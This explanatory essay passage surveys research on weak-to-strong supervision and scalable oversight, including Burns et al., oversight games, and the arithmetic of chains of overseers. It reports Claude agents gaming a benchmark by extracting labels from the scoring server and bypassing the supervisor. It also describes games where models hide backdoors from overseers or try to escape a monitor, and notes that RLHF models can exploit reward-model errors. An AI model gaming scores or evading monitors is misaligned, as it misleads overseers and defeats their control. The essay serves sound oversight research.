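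Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. The research group EleutherAI later tested several variations on the method, and only a version of this confidence reward showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

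On chess puzzles, the large model could recover over 40% of the gap between the models when that gap was small, but it recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. It did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, where it usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is the most worrying result, because reward models make the same prediction in RLHF.

### The best results of 2026

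By 2026, researchers could recover almost all of the gap on some tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the student had four billion. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods, and their best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. The Claude agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days they had a method that recovered 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

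According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on programming. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The methods may have depended on features of the small models and data the agents had worked with.

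The agents also looked for ways to get a high score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and chose that answer. On the programming task, agents ran the programs to find out whether they worked. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one answer at a time, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose.

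The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, but they recognised them when they inspected the agents' work, and disqualified the entries. They could still understand everything the agents had done. A supervisor who could see only the scores would have accepted the tricks as progress.

In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the student learns only from the supervisor's labels that are most likely to be right. A small network reads the supervisor's internal activity and estimates whether each label is correct. The network learns this from questions with known answers, which can come from a different test in the same format.

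The table shows their results on general-knowledge questions, where the supervisor got 52.6% right. The third column uses the formula above. The last column is the recovery measure that Uzunoğlu and colleagues use, which counts only what the student gained from training.

| How the student learned | Student's accuracy | Gap recovered from the supervisor | Share of the possible training gain |
|---|---|---|---|
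| No training | 79.4% | 0.78 | 0 |
| Randomly chosen labels | 86.0% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Labels chosen by the filter | 87.1% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 1 | 1 |

The student was already far better than its supervisor before any training, so by the usual formula it would have recovered 78% of the gap without learning anything from the supervisor. A high score therefore doesn't show that the supervision was good, and researchers should also report how the student performs without it.

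Mathematics was a harder test of the filter. A supervisor that solved about 4% of competition problems helped raise a student from 18.9% to 26.6%, nearly as much as correct labels did (27.4%). In chess, a student trained on filtered labels beat one trained on the official moves, by 44.1% to 39.9%. Most of the gain came from which puzzles the filter picked, because the student still scored 43.6% when trained on the official moves for those puzzles. The filter's preference for easier puzzles doesn't explain the gain for a student of this size, which did no better when trained on random puzzles of the same difficulty than on a random sample of all puzzles. Some of the moves the filter kept were also better than the official answers, so the answer key was partly at fault, as in the medical tests.

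These results are encouraging for training one model with another. They would be harder to repeat with a human supervisor, because the filter reads the supervisor's internal activity, which nobody can do with a person. The filter also needs some questions with known answers, and it worked less well when the task format changed.

### Four games of oversight

The students in these experiments weren't trying to defeat their supervisors. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the stronger system does try. They had language models play four games in which an opponent tries to get past an overseer.

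- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge has to choose the right answer after two models have argued for different ones.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and the overseer tries to detect it. The program must still pass its normal tests.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to prevent it, and a third model decides what happens.

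Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings to measure each model's general ability. Under the Elo formula from chess, a 400-point gap means users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The researchers then rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent, and looked at how those ratings rose with general ability.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Mafia, both roles improved, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. The stronger attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

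From these trends, the researchers estimated how often an overseer would succeed if the system it had to control were 400 points more capable:

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate had by far the highest success rate, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas an overseer who played at random in the other games would almost never win. Success generally fell further as the gap grew, and in Debate it approached the 50% expected from guessing.

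The estimates already assume that the overseers use the best possible number of intermediate models, a strategy the next part examines. They also depend on Chatbot Arena ratings, which partly measure style, and on models that were only acting as instructed. For example, pretending to escape from a fictional company is different from actually escaping. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the finding that the same gap in ability can affect tasks very differently.

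### A chain of overseers

An overseer may be able to control a system slightly more capable than itself, even if it can't control one that is far more capable. People could supervise a slightly superhuman system and, if they had good reason to trust it, use it to supervise a more capable one. In principle, they could repeat this until they reached a system they could never have supervised directly.

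Burns and colleagues had tried a chain like this without opponents. In chess, two intermediate models clearly improved the largest students' results. In their preliminary tests, the chain helped only slightly on language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences. Uzunoğlu and colleagues had more success in chess. Their largest student solved 48.2% of the puzzles after a chain and 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly. Without the filter, the chain gained only one percentage point.

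A chain works only if every link holds, so if the links are independent, the chance that it works is the product of the chances that each link holds. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and a point of general ability is worth one point in the oversight game. The table compares a game that gives the overseer a 400-point advantage with one that gives it none.

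| Equal steps in the chain | Success with a 400-point advantage | Success with no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With four steps, each system is 200 points more capable than its overseer. The overseer's advantage in the game still puts it 200 points ahead, so it wins each step 76% of the time and all four about 33% of the time (0.76⁴). With eight steps, each step is easier, but there are more chances to fail. In a game with no advantage for the overseer, using a chain only lowers the chance of success.

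Choosing the right number of steps therefore matters less than choosing a task that favours the overseer. Even the best chain in the table fails two times out of three. For a ten-step chain to work 90% of the time, each step must succeed about 99% of the time, which is a far higher success rate than in any of the four games.

A company that kept building more capable models would also have to succeed every time. If the whole process has a 10% chance of failing each time, the company is more likely than not to have lost control after seven rounds.

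### When overseers share mistakes

These calculations assume that the links fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real links may depend on each other, which could make the result better or worse.

Suppose a chain has ten overseers, each of whom succeeds 95% of the time. If their failures are independent, the whole chain works about 60% of the time. If they all have the same blind spot, they succeed or fail together, and the chain works 95% of the time. A shared blind spot can therefore make a long chain more likely to work. But if the overseers fail, nobody further along will notice, and adding a second overseer with the same blind spot at each step won't help. Two independent overseers who each miss 5% of problems would together miss only 0.25%, while two with the same blind spot would still miss 5%.

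Small errors can also build up without any link clearly failing, unless models keep correcting the mistakes they inherit. If each model keeps all its supervisor's mistakes and adds new ones on 3% of questions, the tenth will be wrong on about 30%. If each model instead corrects half the mistakes it inherits, the error rate will never rise above 6%, because at that level each model corrects as many mistakes as it adds.

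Weaker judges can't correct a mistake that every model in the chain shares, and comparing the models' answers won't reveal it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this for simple mathematical learners. If three supervisors rate an answer 6, 7 and 8, their disagreement looks the same whether the right rating is 7 or 2. Telling those cases apart requires independent evidence about the right rating.

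That evidence needn't be extensive. Li and Cai show that the number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many unresolved differences the supervisors have, not on how complex the student is. In a chain of AI overseers, people could supply such labels by checking a sample of answers at every step. This gets harder towards the end of the chain, where people can check fewer answers.

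### Drawing out knowledge or copying mistakes

Weak supervision might work because the strong model can already do the task. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also be somewhat able to judge whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to show it which question to answer. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical model of this process, in which weak labels direct the strong model towards something it has already learned.

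Much of the evidence fits this reading. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments beat their supervisors in almost every setting. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. And a supervisor that solves 4% of mathematics problems probably could not have taught its student much mathematics.

But students also learned to copy mistakes. Their rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned the supervisor's errors. On language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues note that with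 unlimited examples, a student trained simply to match the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly.

Both things can happen at once, because some mistakes are easier to learn than others. Suppose a student can draw only straight lines, and the correct answers lie on one. If a supervisor's labels are alternately ten too high and ten too low, the errors cancel out with enough points, and the student's line is nearly right. A second supervisor, whose labels are always two too high, is far more accurate, but the student's line will also be two too high. Li and Cai prove more generally that the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher.

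People often make consistent mistakes. Raters tend to trust confident answers, for example, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing can probably learn to predict that. Burns and colleagues warn that models may therefore be more likely to imitate the mistakes of human supervisors than those in their experiments, where a large model had to learn a small model's odd mistakes. They also note that their large models had been trained on human-level answers to many kinds of question before the experiments began. A superhuman model's most valuable knowledge may not appear in anything people have written, so it could be harder to draw out.

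Their experiments also left out the last step of RLHF. The students learned from labels on a fixed set of examples, which nobody had written to fool the supervisor. In RLHF, the model writes the answers itself, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores highly. The model can therefore learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, even ones that rarely matter in ordinary examples. This may explain why students trained on weak labels usually beat their supervisors, while the models in the reading and programming tasks became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

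Researchers could test the two readings by training a much stronger model on the judgements of people who have three minutes per question, then looking only at new questions that most such people get wrong. If the model answers those correctly, the judgements have drawn out what it knows. If it gives the common wrong answers, it has learned to predict its judges. The test needs questions that someone can answer with more time, so it can't show what the model would do on questions that nobody can answer.
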